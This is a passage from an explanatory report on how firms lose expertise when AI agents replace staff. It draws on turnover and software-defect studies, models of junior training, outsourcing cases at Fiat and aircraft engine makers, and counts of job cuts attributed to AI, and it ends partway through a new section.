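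### Set procedures and turnover

The harm from turnover also depends on how a firm organizes its work. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) analyzed 48 months of data from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But the damage was smaller at stores whose managers insisted on the chain's prescribed procedures than at stores whose managers tolerated variation.

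The stores all belonged to one chain and sold the same goods under the same rules, so they are easier to compare than unrelated companies. But strict managers may also have been better in other ways, which would make their stores cope better with turnover for reasons unrelated to procedures.

Their result fits Levitt and colleagues' finding that much of the learning at the car plant was in the equipment and the organization of the work. It also suggests that substitution is safest where a firm's procedures accurately describe the work. An AI agent can follow those procedures on every shift, so the firm should lose little. However, most retail tasks repeat many times a day, so a gap in the written procedure shows up much sooner than one like Marta's quarter-end delay.

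### Departures and software defects

Individual departures are easier to study in software, because version control systems record who changed each line of code and when. In 2010, Audris Mockus used these records to study a large switching system at the telecommunications company Avaya. According to *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011), parts of the software close to a recent departure had more defects that customers later reported. Newcomers did not raise the number of defects, perhaps because they started with simple tasks. Code complexity mattered most, but Mockus's measures of organizational change explained over 20% of the differences in how prone the code was to faults.

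That is far more than the roughly 1% that turnover explains in the meta-analyses of quality. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for parts of a single system and the second is for whole firms. A firm's average quality includes all the work that a departure didn't affect, so the average can easily hide a serious problem in one place.

Other studies have not always found the same pattern. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied Mockus's model to Google's Chrome browser and found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects. Foucault and colleagues studied five open-source projects, including the web framework Rails, and found that developers had to fix bugs more often in the parts of the software where newcomers to the project had been most active.

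The circumstances of the departures may explain some of this disagreement. Donadelli and colleagues point out that Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing at the time and that layoffs were common. Chrome was not in that position. In open-source projects, anyone can contribute, and many people drop out after a short time without understanding much of the system. Avaya, where departures did the most damage, is also the closest of these cases to a firm that cuts experienced staff for AI. But it is only one company, and Mockus's evidence is a pattern in its records, not the result of an experiment.

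### The truck factor

Software developers use a rule of thumb called the truck factor, or bus factor, to judge how exposed a project is before anyone leaves. It is the smallest number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before the project was in serious trouble. Definitions vary, but a common one counts a project as in trouble once more than half of its files have nobody left who knows them.

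Suppose the company's payment software has ten components and four engineers, who know the following parts.

| Engineer | Components known | Components nobody else knows |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Tom | 5, 6, 7 | none |
| Priya | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| Jonas | 9, 10 | 10 |

If Marta leaves, no one knows four of the components, which is less than half. If Tom leaves too, no one knows components 5 and 6 either, which brings the total to six. No single departure leaves more than five components without an expert, so the truck factor is 2. If Priya learns components 1 and 2, no two departures can leave more than five without an expert, and the truck factor rises to 3.

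If the company keeps Marta as its expert and gives the work of the other three engineers to AI agents, four components lose their experts at once. The truck factor falls to 1, because if Marta leaves too, nobody knows any of the ten components. The software may run just as well the next day, so managers couldn't tell from its performance that the truck factor had changed.

In 2016 Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found that it was only 1 or 2 for 65% of them. These figures are approximate, because when the researchers asked developers from some of the projects, only about half of those who answered agreed at least partly with the estimate.

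The truck factor also treats every component as equally important. In the example, a truck factor of 2 seems to mean that the company could manage without Marta, but her four components might include the one that releases the payments. A manager deciding whose work to give to an agent would learn more from the last column of the table than from the truck factor.

### Files with no one left who knows them

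Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, measured how much knowledge software projects lost when developers left. They assumed that the last person to change a line of code is the one who understands it, and called a file abandoned once at least 90% of its lines belonged to people who had left. They counted the files that became abandoned each quarter. At Avaya the average was 209, but in the worst 5% of quarters it was 797.

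Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects and found even more extreme losses in most of them. The table gives the number of files abandoned per quarter in four of the eight.

| Project | Median quarter | Average quarter | Average of the worst 5% of quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editor) | 0 | 6 | 65 |
| Kodi (media player) | 76 | 134 | 1,069 |
| Chromium (web browser) | 194 | 268 | 700 |
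| Linux (operating system) | 233 | 297 | 1,218 |

GIMP had no abandoned files in at least half of its quarters, so a manager who looked at a typical quarter would have seen no risk. Estimates of the worst cases are uncertain because there were so few bad quarters. The researchers had only 18 quarters of data for Kodi, so the worst 5% amounts to less than one quarter. They found the same lopsided pattern with two-week periods, which gave them more data.

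A company's yearly turnover rate can mislead because it doesn't show how quickly people leave. *Companies face special challenges when employee departures pick up speed* (LSE Business Review, 2015) argues that this speed may matter as much as the yearly rate. The rate is the same whether ten engineers leave one by one, each with time to brief the others, or all leave in one week.

Rigby and colleagues also simulated departures by choosing leavers at random. These simulations and the truck factor tended to overestimate actual losses, probably because the people most invested in a project are less likely to leave it. This protects against losses only when employees choose whether to leave. If a company lays people off based on salary or how much of their work an agent can do, the most knowledgeable may be among the first to go.

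The researchers also looked for possible successors by finding people who had worked on the same or related files. Their method identified the actual successor 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome. They estimated that having successors could reduce the risk of loss by up to 15%.

Counting edited lines is a rough way to measure knowledge. Someone who reviews every change may know a file thoroughly without having written any of it, and a line containing a single bracket counts as much as one containing a difficult calculation. AI agents make the measure less reliable, because when an agent rewrites a file under an engineer's name, she looks like its expert in the records even if she only glanced at the result. A firm could then appear to have an active owner for every file while fewer and fewer people understand the code.

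Abandoned files also tend to stay in use. In seven of the eight projects that Nassif and Robillard studied, at least a quarter of such files were still there two years later, and no active developer had reworked them enough to take them over. In five of the projects, more than half were. A program can keep running that long after it has died in Naur's sense, so a few months after replacing staff may be too early for a firm to check its results.

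## How expertise is renewed when AI agents do the junior work

A firm keeps people who understand a system only if newcomers learn it before the experienced staff leave. Firms have seldom had to plan for this, because juniors picked up the knowledge while doing simple work that somebody had to do anyway. If AI agents take over that work and the firm stops hiring juniors, it can lose its knowledge without laying anyone off. Economists have modeled how this might happen, and there is now some evidence on junior hiring and on how much people learn when AI helps them.

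### What junior work teaches

Suppose Marta had a junior colleague, Elif, who checks each morning that the bank received the payment file and follows up on payments that bounced. The work doesn't need an engineer as experienced as Marta. But by doing it, Elif gradually learns which error messages are harmless, which suppliers change banks without telling anyone, and why Marta is still waiting at two in the morning at the end of a quarter. An agent can do this work, and once it does, the company has no obvious reason to employ Elif.

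*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes password resets, basic contract review and boilerplate code as junior tasks. Each has little value on its own, but together they teach the judgment a senior job requires. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of how junior software engineers develop, describes a team that deliberately uses such tasks to train newcomers. The team gives them simple jobs without explaining how to do them, then larger ones, and finally asks them to find a problem and try to solve it.

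A firm that stops hiring juniors may not notice any effect for years. For example, a company might have 20 engineers who know its systems well and 10 juniors who each need five years to reach that level. Each year two experts leave, two juniors take their place, and the company hires two more juniors. If it stops hiring, it will still have 20 experts five years later, because the juniors it already has keep maturing. After that it loses two experts a year. Even if it starts hiring again as soon as the number drops, the new juniors will need five years to become experts, and by then only about 10 experts will be left.

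### When training a junior still pays

Most juniors can't pay to be trained, and a promise to pay later is hard to enforce, so they work in exchange for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That income covers the associate's salary and compensates the firm for the risk that a rival will hire the associate once trained. The economist Gary Becker identified this risk as the reason firms underinvest in skills useful to other employers.

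*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models what happens when AI does the work that juniors do in exchange for training. In the model, the outcome depends on the ratio of what a fully trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If this ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72), training juniors is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter and may stop being worthwhile.

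A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Let a trained engineer's work be worth Y a year, and let both sides discount future income at a rate r. The junior hands over everything she produces for T years and then leaves as an expert. She could also leave earlier and sell what she already knows. To keep her, the firm can have taught her by year t at most enough to produce

y(t) = Y·e^(−r(T−t))

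At that level, leaving now and finishing her training are worth the same to her. The firm's total gain in today's money is T·Y·e^(−rT), which is largest when T = 1/r. The junior therefore starts at Y/e, or about 37% of an expert's output. The firm teaches her that much immediately, because she would produce too little without it, and teaches her the rest in exchange for her work.

Suppose AI can do all work worth up to *a* per year at almost no cost. If *a* is below Y/e (the condition Y/a > e), the bargain survives, because the firm was going to teach the junior that much at the start anyway. If *a* is higher, the junior has to start at *a*, the firm has less left to trade, and training lasts only ln(Y/a)/r years. The table assumes that a trained engineer's work is worth €300,000 a year and that r is 20%.

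| Value of AI's work alone | Ratio Y/a | Length of training | Firm's gain per junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 years | €552,000 |
| €150,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | €520,000 |
| €200,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 years | €405,000 |
| €250,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 years | €228,000 |

The gain does not include the cost of teaching. If teaching each junior took €300,000 worth of senior engineers' time, the company would still train juniors in the first three cases but not in the fourth. Falling somewhat below e is therefore not a disaster, and the gain shrinks slowly at first.

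AI can also make the trained engineer more productive, which the table leaves out. If AI alone produced €200,000 and an engineer using it produced €600,000, the ratio between them would be 3 again, and training a junior would be worth twice as much as before AI. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for real occupations, so the model can't yet predict which ones will stop training juniors.

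The model also covers only skills that a junior could sell to another employer. Most of what Marta knows about the payments program would be worthless anywhere else. In principle, this gives her company more reason to pay for someone to learn it, since no rival would hire them away for it. But juniors learn both kinds of knowledge while doing the same work. If the company stops hiring them because general training is no longer profitable, it will have no juniors to learn about the quarter-end delay.

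### Who learns from whom

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, showed that expertise can suffer even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In his model people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. An expert's project consists of N units of routine work, of which machines can do I, so every active expert takes on N − I novices. Only the best experts are active, so their skills spread and the next generation is better than the last. Over the long run, output grows in each generation by a factor of

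(N − I)^θ

where θ is larger when exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's numerical example N is 2.7, I is 1 and θ is 0.5, which gives 1.7^0.5, or growth of about 30% per generation. If machines learn to do a little more and I rises to 1.2, growth falls to about 22%.

Output rises at first, because machines do the routine work better than novices. But each of the best experts now needs fewer novices, and those they no longer take on go to less skilled experts and learn less. These novices can't pay the best experts to train them, because they have no savings and their wages can't fall below zero. Something similar could happen inside a company that moves a junior employee to a team whose work teaches her little, even though its number of junior staff would stay the same.

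Ide's model is a simplification, since real juniors don't become exact copies of their mentors and also learn by themselves. But its premise has some support. Ide cites a 2026 study by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues of office closures and a later return to the office at a Fortune 500 firm. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. AI could also have the opposite effect to the one in the example if it saves experts enough supervision time for each to run more projects and train more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the example better, but says that researchers haven't yet tracked which mentors juniors end up with.

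### Knowledge as a by-product of solving problems

A third model, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), concerns the effort people put into understanding a problem. It starts from the observation that people who solve their own problems usually learn something general along the way. If an engineer traces a rare fault to get her own system running again and publishes what she found, thousands of others benefit. If an AI agent fixes the fault instead, she no longer has that reason to trace it, and the shared knowledge that came as a by-product is lost.

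Shared knowledge in the model also loses value over time because the world changes, so a society has to keep adding to it. This knowledge makes specific advice useful. As the stock shrinks, people gain less from learning, so they learn less, and the stock may shrink further.

Whether this decline feeds on itself depends on how strongly people cut their effort when learning pays less. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort so that this elasticity is 1/(α − 1), where α describes how steeply the cost rises. Total collapse can sustain itself only if

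1/(α − 1) > 4

With α = 1.5, the elasticity of effort with respect to the payoff to learning is 2, so a 10% fall in that payoff reduces effort by about 19%. Shared knowledge then settles at a lower level but survives. With α = 1.2, the elasticity is 5, and the same fall reduces effort by about 41%. In that case, a society that starts with too little shared knowledge loses all of it, and once AI advice passes a certain accuracy, every society loses it, whatever its starting level.

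*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension, where some knowledge survives the collapse. The critique also cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Such sharing is the kind of by-product the model describes, although less activity on one site doesn't prove that programmers know less.

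The mechanism applies naturally to a single company, where the shared stock of knowledge is what its engineers understand about its systems. The objection about AI is weaker here, because an agent's general training covers little or nothing about one firm's systems. But a company, unlike a society of strangers, has managers who can counter the loss by paying engineers to trace faults and write up what they find, even when an agent could fix the problem faster.

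### Whether firms are hiring fewer juniors

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed figures. It uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026, and groups occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

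The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment of young workers fell in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. One would expect this if firms were keeping the people who hold tacit knowledge and hiring fewer who might acquire it.

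Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, is smaller in national surveys, and follows some differences between occupations that predate ChatGPT. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms using résumés and job postings for 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, and after six quarters it had fallen about 10% relative to senior employment. But firms that adopted AI early may have been about to cut junior hiring for other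 reasons. It is also hard to attribute the start of the decline to agents, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and no agent could yet do a junior's job.

Other recent work makes the cause less certain. According to a research note by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), a 2026 study by Tucker found that early-career hiring dropped in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, but that after adjustment some of these trends may have begun earlier. Johnston and Makridis, using data through 2024, found that sectors more exposed to AI had gained jobs. Young people's prospects in exposed jobs seem to have worsened, and AI probably explains part of it, but nobody can say how much.

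Headcounts also don't measure changes in the work juniors do. In a March 2026 McKinsey survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected it to decrease hiring. Yet a third of employers said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from.

### Learning with an AI assistant

A junior who keeps her job may still learn less if AI does the difficult part of it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomized experiment with 52 mostly junior software developers. All of them wrote code with Trio, a library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Afterward everyone took a quiz on the library without help. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code.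 The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Within the AI group, scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or who kept pasting in errors for it to fix, scored below 40%. Others scored 65% or more, about as well as the group without AI. Some of them asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. Some asked for explanations along with the code, and a few had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. So working out the problem oneself at some stage preserved learning, and the assistant could help with that.

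These subgroups had two to seven people each. Participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones may have learned more whatever approach they took. The quiz came right after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. An agent that completes the whole task alone would leave a junior even less to work out than this assistant did.

Evidence from workplaces is scarcer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers where doctors had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterward. The doctors were experienced, so the study concerns losing a skill rather than acquiring one. It was observational, so a change in workload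 or patients could account for some of the drop.

### AI as a teacher, and skills that need no successor

AI may also make it easier to become an expert. Elif could ask an assistant to explain any part of the payments code at any hour without worrying about bothering Marta. Customer-support agents at one company learned from an AI tool's suggestions. Better-prepared juniors could start on harder work and reach a higher level, which is the rising ceiling in Garicano and Rayo's model. But an assistant can only teach what it has access to, so it couldn't explain the reason for the quarter-end delay, which nobody has written down.

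Juniors might also learn by checking what agents produce. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* describes a possible call center career in which someone starts out working alongside an AI voice agent, handles the calls it can't resolve, then evaluates its quality, designs its conversations and finally supervises operations. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay to develop juniors this way or hire fewer of them and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

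Some skills may not need to be passed on. Few programmers can write the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and companies don't suffer for it, because compilers are reliable and specialists elsewhere maintain them. If agents become as dependable at routine coding or contract review, a firm that keeps training people to do these by hand will waste money. Knowledge of the firm's own systems is different, because no outside specialist has it. A reliable agent could still run the payments program for years, as long as somebody tells it when the finance department changes its schedule.

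A firm that does want a successor may have to pay for practice separately. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that routine work used to help pay for learning, and that as machines take over this work, people will need time set aside for practice that produces little immediate output. For the quarter-end delay, this might mean having Elif run the program with Marta on four nights a year, even though the agent could do it alone.

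## What outsourcing shows about losing the ability to judge the work

From the 1990s on, many companies outsourced design, engineering and IT work, and some later found that their own staff could no longer tell good work from bad. Replacing staff with AI agents is similar in that the firm still gets the output but its own people stop producing it. The research explains fairly well how firms lose this judgment, but it is harder to say how often they do, because the most detailed evidence comes from a few companies that got into trouble.

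### From handing over the work to losing control of it

Suppose Marta's company had hired a contractor to run and maintain the payments program. Marta still writes the specifications, which tell the contractor what the program must do, and checks the contractor's work. For the first year or two she does both well, because she ran the program for so long.

Then the contractor rewrites part of the code to suit a new bank, and later another part. Marta approves the changes but no longer works on the program, so her knowledge of it gradually goes out of date. Her specifications become vaguer because she can't tell which details matter now, and the contractor has to guess at what she leaves out. She also misses more of its mistakes. If the company then wants the program back, nobody there can run it, and the only people who could teach its staff work for the contractor.

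As a firm gets worse at checking a contractor's work, the work can appear to improve. Suppose the contractor makes 500 changes a year and 10 of them (2%) contain a fault. While Marta is still in practice, she catches 8 and the other 2 reach the live program. A few years later she catches 3, and 7 get through. A manager who counts the faults found in review will see them fall from 8 a year to 3, and may well conclude that the contractor is getting better.

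### Engine makers and the parts they bought

The classic argument for keeping knowledge of work that a firm no longer does comes from the aircraft engine industry. An engine combines parts from many technical fields, and its maker buys many of them. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, argued that deciding to buy a part is different from deciding to give up the knowledge behind it, and that such firms need to know more than they make. Technologies improve at different speeds, so a new version of one part may no longer suit the others. Parts also affect one another in ways that nobody predicted. The firm that puts the product together has to solve both problems, and it can't if it understands only the parts it makes.

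Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, studied the three largest engine makers, which he called A, B and C. His clearest example is the external gearbox, which had seemed safe to outsource because it had relied on the same technologies for twenty years and engineers understood well how it connected to the engine. A and C left its design and manufacture to specialist suppliers and greatly reduced their own work on gearboxes. Then Boeing's 777 airliner required engines of unprecedented size, and the old understanding of that connection no longer held. In 1997 bearings in one of the new gearboxes seized for lack of lubrication, which grounded the Airbus A330s of two airlines. Debris from the bearings in another led an airline to suspend transatlantic flights. B, which got its gearboxes from a supplier in its own corporate group, had no such trouble.

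C's technical director told Prencipe, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!" A had worked in partnership with its supplier, with both development teams in one place, but this close cooperation did not make up for the knowledge A had lost. Two failures could still be ordinary design errors, but patents, a rough measure of technical knowledge, also suggest that C lost knowledge. C's share of the industry's gearbox patents fell relative to its share of all patents, while B's rose.

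C did much better with engine controls, even though it made none of the hardware. In the 1980s it was slower than its rivals to switch from hydraulic and mechanical controls to digital electronics, and it had trouble fitting the new systems to its engines. It then developed its own knowledge of digital electronics, formed long-term research partnerships with universities, and caught up. Its engineers could specify, assess and test the hardware it bought, and they wrote the core software that governs the engine. Prencipe (2000) argued that judging hardware in this way requires a deep understanding of how the parts work inside, as well as how they connect.

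### What Fiat forgot

The Italian carmaker Fiat designed its cars in-house until the 1990s, when it began giving suppliers more and more of the work to save on research facilities and gain access to their knowledge of electronics. Becker and Zirpoli (2011), in *Beyond product architecture*, traced what followed through 77 interviews at Fiat, its research centers and its suppliers. At the peak, suppliers did 85% of the design work, measured by the value of the car. They designed whole systems, such as brakes, dashboards, air conditioning, and airbags with seat belts, while most of Fiat's engineers on a car project became coordinators.

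Fiat's managers thought the company could specialize in how a car's parts fit together and leave the parts to others. Electronics undermined this plan by making the parts more dependent on each other. Engineers could once design the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust, separately from the engine. After a sensor in the exhaust began sending readings to software that adjusted the fuel, a change to the converter or the engine affected the other. Fiat's project engineers then had to manage interactions between parts they had never designed.

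Fiat gave suppliers vague and incomplete specifications. Some parts then didn't work well together, so the suppliers had to redesign them, Fiat had to negotiate who would pay, and the cars came out late. For other parts, Fiat asked for better performance than the car needed, which also raised costs. Most of the cars performed well by the time they went on sale, but the delays and redesign costs made it hard for them to break even.

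Fiat's research centers still employed engineers who understood the components in depth. But about 3,200 people worked on car projects, and the engineers among them had only a vague idea of how to design the components they were supposed to integrate. A list of the firm's experts would not have revealed this problem, because it would not have shown that they worked apart from the people making the decisions.

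### How Fiat got its knowledge back

Fiat came close to bankruptcy in 2004, partly because of outsourcing and partly because it had too few new models and was losing market share. By then its managers wanted to bring the outsourced work back but had, as one of them put it, "no money and no time." They hired some engineers in the fields Fiat had neglected and rotated staff between the research centers, the engineering department and Magneti Marelli, an electronics supplier that Fiat owned.

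*How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* (Zirpoli and Becker, 2017) describes the larger change at Fiat, which began in 2005 under a new chief executive and chief technology officer. In each market segment, Fiat's engineers took charge of designing all the key systems for one car, the template. Suppliers could then adapt the template's solutions to develop later models in that segment, sometimes entire cars. Fiat also contracted and paid suppliers to teach its engineers specific things.

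Fiat decided what its own people needed to master based on how much a part affected the qualities buyers cared about most and how strongly it interacted with the rest of the car.

| Part | Effect on what buyers valued most | Interaction with the rest of the car | What Fiat did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | High | High | Designed it in-house |
| Brakes | High | Low | Bought the design, with very detailed specifications |
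| Safety system | Low | High | Designed it jointly with the supplier |
| Air conditioning | Low | Low | Bought the design, with broad specifications |

Fiat developed the Bravo in 18 months, eight fewer than the Stilo, on which the Bravo was based. This comparison overstates the new system's effect, because a car that reuses an earlier design should take less time anyway. Computer simulation had also cut the number of prototypes per car from 215 to 24 over ten years. The interviews are better evidence that Fiat's engineers regained influence over technical decisions than that the templates alone saved the time.

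The two accounts of the recovery don't quite agree on how much work came back. The earlier paper reports that the suppliers' share of design fell from 85% to about 50%, while the later one describes Fiat recovering without bringing the work back in-house. Either way, Fiat could not afford to take everything back. Nearly a decade passed between its big push to outsource in 1996 and the first templates.

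### Bringing IT work back in-house

Continental Airlines brought work back on a larger scale than Fiat could. IT World Canada's *IT comes back home* describes how the airline had outsourced nearly all its IT to the services company EDS. Four years later, in 1995, its new head of IT, Wejman, had a staff of about a dozen. She built the staff up to 400 and brought work back until about half of it was in-house. Continental could hire people with general IT skills, but they would still have had to learn the airline's own systems from EDS or from the few people who had stayed.

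*Understanding knowledge re-integration in information systems backsourcing* surveyed 120 British firms that had recently taken IT work back, and found that such firms know less than the suppliers they are leaving, which puts the return at risk. A firm may also discover its loss of knowledge only by accident. In a reader's comment on MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?*, Bill Young, who runs workshops on using outside suppliers, gave an anecdote about an energy distributor that had outsourced its engineering. The distributor realized only after costs rose that it no longer understood its high-voltage cables and transformers well enough to plan investments.

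### When outsourcing does harm and when it doesn't

Surveys suggest that Fiat's problem is not unusual. Handley (2012) found that, among 198 outsourcing initiatives, those in which the firm had lost more of its own capability performed worse. The loss also made it harder to build a cooperative relationship with the supplier, which is the usual remedy when outsourcing goes badly. Firms lost more capability when they had not properly assessed what they had before outsourcing. *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance* (Weigelt, 2009) used survey and archival data on how banks adopted internet banking. Banks that relied more on outsourcing performed worse in the market, though the harm was smaller where a bank already had experience with related technology. Weigelt argues that a bank can buy a technology but learns to build it into its business partly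 by doing the work. Banks with weaker technical staff may also have outsourced more, which could account for some of the difference.

*The limit to outsourcing* (2013) found that outsourcing can improve a firm's performance in the market up to a point, after which performance falls. Firms with few resources of their own could outsource more before reaching that point, presumably because they had less knowledge to lose.

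*Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) proposes that what a firm can safely outsource depends on whether its engineers can predict how the parts of a product will affect one another, and on how fast the underlying technology changes. A personal computer maker can safely buy standard parts because the connections between them are fixed and the knowledge behind those connections is stable. A firm facing unpredictable interactions and fast change does better to keep the work in-house. Between these extremes, a firm can buy the parts as long as it keeps its knowledge of how they work. In hard disk drives, Fujitsu relied on suppliers as much as its competitors did but continued its own research on components. When a new kind of recording head made the parts of a drive depend on one another more closely, Fujitsu handled the change best.

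This rule needs caution, because the gearbox met both conditions for safe outsourcing until the engines got bigger. In the payments program, the format of the file sent to the bank is a good candidate for outsourcing because the bank publishes it and any error shows up the same night. The start time is not, because it depends on what the finance department is doing, which no specification covers.

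A firm can also both make and buy. Toyota involves its suppliers closely in designing its cars but has always developed some component technology itself, which is expensive. To keep the skill, engine makers sometimes only define the requirements for a control system in one engine program and do most of the development in the next. Fiat's templates follow the same principle. Zirpoli and Becker, citing research on manufacturers, suggest that a firm may get most of the learning from doing a small share of the work. In their account, though, practicing only occasionally can leave the derived models with outdated technology.

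### How far AI agents resemble contractors

Marta loses her judgment whether a contractor or an agent runs and maintains the program, because either way she stops practicing. The count of faults found in review can mislead in the same way in both cases. But the outsourcing studies cover only human suppliers, who differ from agents in ways that could make the loss easier or harder to repair.

A contractor's engineers learn the program by running it. They may find out about the finance department's delays, and the company can question them, hire them or pay them to teach, as Fiat did. An agent's underlying model usually does not learn from its work for one customer, so only what the agent or its software writes down, such as logs, notes and instructions, carries over from one night to the next. The company can own these records, which is an advantage over a contractor who takes the knowledge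 along when the contract ends. An agent can also keep a complete record of the commands it ran, which few contractors would supply. But someone has to understand the records to use them.

Depending on an AI vendor carries a different risk from depending on a contractor, which might raise its prices or lose its best engineers. The vendor can change or withdraw the model behind an agent, and the replacement may respond differently to the same instructions. The company would then need someone like Marta to write a test of whether the new model still handles the quarter-end correctly. A firm can run a freely available model on its own computers and keep the same version as long as it likes, but it then has to maintain the model itself and forgo later improvements unless it switches. Firms that keep their instructions, notes and test cases in a form that any vendor's agent can use could change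 vendors in days or weeks, whereas Fiat had to find and train engineers.

An agent can work at any hour, and the firm can run as many copies as it is willing to pay for. This removes some of the delays and shortages of outsourcing but adds to the work of checking. Suppose the agent makes errors in 1% of its changes, compared with 2% for the contractor, but makes 2,000 changes a year instead of 500. The number of faults doubles from 10 to 20. If Marta, who is out of practice, still catches 30% of them, 14 reach the live program instead of 7, and she has four times as many changes to read.

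The firm can have other agents check the work, at far less cost than hiring a second contractor to review the first. These checks are likely to work well when the right answer can be tested, such as whether each payment matches an invoice. They are weaker when the mistake comes from something nobody wrote down, because a second agent reading the same documents would also start the payments at one o'clock. Copies of the same model may also share other blind spots.

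The comparison with outsourcing is weakest when a firm wants to regain its ability to judge the work. Fiat could hire engineers and learn from suppliers because outsourcing had moved the experience of designing dashboards and brakes to other companies, where people still did that work every day. If agents take over a kind of work across a whole industry, fewer people anywhere will do it, and a firm that changes its mind, as some have after cutting jobs for AI, will have fewer experienced people to hire. For the payments program, the firm could turn only to former employees, who may no longer remember it.

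Agents do make it cheaper to prevent the loss. A company that has staff and a contractor do the same job pays for it twice, which most companies would call waste. With an agent, the company pays mainly for its own people's time. It could have Marta or Elif handle the payments one week in ten and compare their decisions with the agent's to find out what the agent missed and what the company's engineers had forgotten.

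## What firms report after replacing staff with AI

Some companies that relied on AI to do their staff's work have since hired people again, while others report that the change went well. Most of these accounts come from executives speaking to customers and investors, and few include detailed reasons for the outcome. Ford is the best-known company whose executives have blamed problems on the loss of experienced employees' knowledge.

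### How many job cuts firms attribute to AI

The most widely quoted count of announced US job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. It also records the reasons employers give for the cuts. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counted 75,321 announced cuts in November 2026 and 692,510 since January. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts (28%) to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same data. They attributed 142,393 of the cuts since January (21%) to AI.

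The AI figure for the year was 160% higher than in the same months of 2025, although total cuts fell by 41%. It still equals only about 0.09% of the country's roughly 160 million workers.

One large company can move the monthly figures a great deal. The November count of job cuts attributed to AI was more than 16 times October's, which was therefore no more than about 1,300. In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. Its plan may therefore account for most of the jump, even though many of those jobs will exist for years. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas sees a broader change, noting in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)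 that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI.

The count also leaves out substitution without layoffs, when a firm doesn't replace people who leave or stops hiring juniors. The gap in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found suggests that such substitution matters at least as much as layoffs.

### Why the stated reason may be wrong

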